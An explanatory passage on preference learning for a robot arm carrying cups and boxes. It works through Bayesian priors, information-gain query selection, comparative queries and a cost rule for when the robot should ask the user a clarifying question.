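Treating all four targets as equally likely is convenient, but it ignores useful evidence if the robot has carried cups for other people. Suppose the speeds those people accepted suggest prior probabilities of 0.10, 0.60, 0.25 and 0.05, from the fastest target to the slowest. After the same "a bit slower", the probabilities become 0.16, 0.73, 0.10 and 0.01. The average target hardly changes, at 0.59 m/s, but 0.6 m/s is now clearly the most probable.

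Boxes need a separate prior, because people accept much higher speeds for them. In the earlier example, this user's cup speed was one standard deviation below average, and box speeds averaged 1.5 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.2. How much that reveals about boxes depends on the correlation ρ (rho) between people's preferences for the two objects. If both sets of preferences follow normal distributions, the best estimate is:

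expected box speed = 1.5 + ρ · (−1) · 0.2

If people who like slow cups always like equally slow boxes, ρ is 1 and the estimate is 1.3 m/s, the same as carrying over the position in the comparison class. If the two preferences are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the cup correction has no effect on the box estimate. With ρ = 0.5, the estimate is 1.4 m/s, and the remaining standard deviation is 0.2 × √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.17 m/s. The estimate for this user's boxes is therefore still very uncertain, and their first comment about one should change it substantially.

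A robot with only one user can't measure ρ, since measuring it requires many people's preferences for both objects. A designer could estimate ρ from other households or start with a low value. With a low value, a mistake about cups does little damage elsewhere.

### Choosing what to show next

The user's reply depends on what the robot shows them, so the robot can choose a delivery partly for what it will learn from the reply. Hirota and colleagues select the trajectory Q with the highest *information gain*:

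I(ω; l | Q) = H(l | Q) − E[H(l | Q, ω)]

Here ω stands for the user's reward weights, l for the reply, and H for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The first term is high when the robot can't predict what the user will say. The second is high when the reply would be hard to predict even if the robot knew the user's weights, for example because the user is undecided between two comments. The best trajectory therefore leaves the robot uncertain about the reply but is easy for the user to comment on.

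The cup offers a simple version. After the first "a bit slower", suppose the user will answer only "slower" or "faster", and always correctly:

| Speed shown | Chance of "faster" | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 m/s | 48% | 1.00 bit |
| 0.5 m/s | 85% | 0.61 bits |
| 0.3 m/s | 97% | 0.20 bits |

Showing 0.65 m/s is best because it divides the probability almost evenly. But if this user can't tell 0.65 m/s from a target of 0.6 or 0.7 m/s, they'll be guessing, and the second term cancels most of the gain. The robot might then learn more by showing the cautious 0.5 m/s.

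To predict a user's replies, Hirota and colleagues assume that the reward is linear and that the weight and trajectory vectors have length 1. The trajectory with the highest reward is then the one whose vector equals the weights. Each possible user therefore has a target point in the latent space, and the most likely reply is the phrase whose direction points from the trajectory shown towards that target. The method uses the target to choose queries but not to train the final reward.

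In both their simulators, queries the method chose led to a good reward sooner than random ones. They also compared the method with three variants. One chose queries the same way but used a weighted sum, not a neural network, as the final reward. The other two trained several reward networks and chose queries on which the networks disagreed. The original method predicted the simulated users' preferences best in both simulators, but it found the best trajectory only slightly faster than the variants in one simulator and equally fast in the other.

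They then tested it on the robot arm with ten new people, and the average survey scores were 8.31% higher than with random queries. This is a modest gain from a small study, well below the 23.9% gain from replacing choices with corrections. Users seem to care more about how they give feedback than about how well the robot picks what to show them, although choosing the queries requires no extra effort from the user.

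### Showing two speeds

The robot could also ask for the target directly, but few people know how fast 0.6 m/s is. The lecture slides *Learning From Humans* make a similar point with colour. "How dark is this blue?" is hard to answer reliably, while "Which blue is darker?" is easy.

People also use comparatives more often, without being asked to, when an alternative resembles what they are describing. Monroe and colleagues recorded 948 games in which one player described one of three colours so that a partner could pick it out. Comparatives appeared in 1.7% of messages when all three colours were very different and in 14.2% when one of the other colours was close to the target. Listeners chose correctly in 97% of rounds when the colours were very different, but in 83% when all three were similar.

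To decide between targets of 0.6 and 0.7 m/s, the obvious pair to show is 0.6 and 0.7 m/s, but a wider pair works better. Suppose the reward is −(v − v\*)², and the robot shows two speeds at equal distances h below and above a midpoint m. The difference in reward between the slower and the faster delivery is:

(m + h − v\*)² − (m − h − v\*)² = 4h(m − v\*)

The sign of the difference depends only on whether the target is below or above the midpoint, but its size grows with h. With a midpoint of 0.65 m/s and a target of 0.6, showing 0.6 and 0.7 m/s gives a difference of 0.01, and showing 0.5 and 0.8 m/s gives 0.03. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the user is therefore more likely to choose correctly between the more widely spaced pair.

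The user has already seen deliveries at 0.5 and 0.8 m/s, so the robot can ask, without moving, "Was the first delivery closer to what you want, or the second?" If the user says the second, the target is probably 0.6 m/s. This inference assumes the user dislikes "too fast" and "too slow" equally. Someone who is mainly afraid of spilling may choose the slower delivery even if their target is 0.7 m/s.

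### When a question is worth the interruption

*Knowing When to Yield* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for deciding when to ask. A simulated household robot receives corrections that may be false, such as a claim that the saltshaker is in cabinet 2. The robot can accept the claim, reject it, go and look, or ask the speaker. It calculates the expected loss of each option and picks the one with the lowest.

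If the claim has a 50% chance of being true and a mistake has a loss of 1, accepting and rejecting the claim both have an expected loss of 0.5. Asking has a loss of 0.25 and looking in the cabinet has a loss of 0.10, so the robot looks. It finds a glass bottle and a plate, and rejects the claim.

Asking becomes less attractive when replies are unreliable. Let γ (gamma) be the chance that a reply settles the matter and η (eta) the chance that such a reply is correct. With the same 50% and equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the expected loss from asking is:

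0.25 + (1 − γ) · 0.5 + γ · (1 − η)

With γ = 0.8 and η = 0.9, this is 0.43, so asking is still better than guessing. With γ = 0.5 and η = 0.8, it is 0.60, so the robot would do better to guess.

A robot can rarely observe a user's preferences directly. It can check whether the cup is full or what speed the user saw, but not what speed the user wants. When it can't check, it has to either act on its estimate or ask, and to choose between them it needs to know how much a question would burden the user. Cheng and colleagues assumed a value for this burden, and they also used simulated speakers.

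The user's decision to correct the arm suggests a limit on how much effort a question would take to answer. With the reward −wv − c/v, a user who wants 0.6 m/s loses about 0.09 points when the arm moves at 0.8 m/s, and this user thought that loss was worth speaking up about. If they were thinking only of the next cup, and if answering a question takes about as much effort as making a correction, the effort of answering is equivalent to losing at most 0.09 points.

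By that measure, the choice between 0.6 and 0.7 m/s isn't worth asking about. If the arm travels at 0.65 m/s, the expected loss is about 0.006 points per delivery, so the benefit of an answer would outweigh the burden of asking only after about 15 cups. The robot is maximally uncertain between the two targets, but the difference hardly matters. It can use 0.65 m/s and wait to see whether the user comments.

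### "Slower for cups, or always?"

The ambiguity matters more for the sturdy box. If the correction applied only to cups, the box should stay at 1.6 m/s. If it applied to everything, keeping the ratio gives 1.2 m/s. When both readings are equally likely, the best compromise is about 1.36 m/s, which loses an average of 0.038 points per delivery. A reliable answer to "Slower for cups, or always?" would therefore save more points than asking loses by the third box, or by the fourth if the robot is already 80% sure that the user meant only cups.

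The timing of the question affects how much it burdens the user. If the robot asks right after the correction, it may ask about boxes it will never carry. It can instead wait until the first box arrives, when the user can also see what the question is about. It should also avoid asking while it is carrying a full cup towards the user.

The question offers only two answers, "cups" and "always", and both may be wrong. A user who wants slower deliveries for hot drinks might say "cups", and the robot would then slow down for iced tea as well. "Always" is riskier, because someone looking at a full cup of coffee may not be thinking of an urgent parcel. After that answer, the robot could raise its estimate of ρ instead of setting it to 1, so that later comments about boxes can still change the estimate.

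Good prior knowledge reduces the need for questions. Cheng and colleagues gave their robot counts of where objects had been in its training data. In 340 new scenarios, this lowered the average penalty for checks and questions by 0.49 compared with treating every claim as equally likely to be true or false, and the robot correctly accepted or rejected 98.8% of claims. The benefit reappeared in a second set of 308 scenarios. The robot was also compared with a simpler method that had the same counts but could only ask questions, and the difference in total penalty was too uncertain to show which was better. Most of the clear benefit came from knowing where objects usually are.

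For the arm, the equivalent is a record of which speeds people have accepted for cups, boxes and other loads. A new robot has no such record and should ask more in its first weeks. A user's patience may also run out, even if each question seems worthwhile on its own. Ten questions in a morning probably burden a user more than ten times as much as one, and the rule of Cheng and colleagues accounts for only one step ahead. A designer could set a daily limit and have the robot use it for questions about scope, whose answers affect every later job, rather than for choosing between 0.6 and 0.7 m/s, which affects only the cup.
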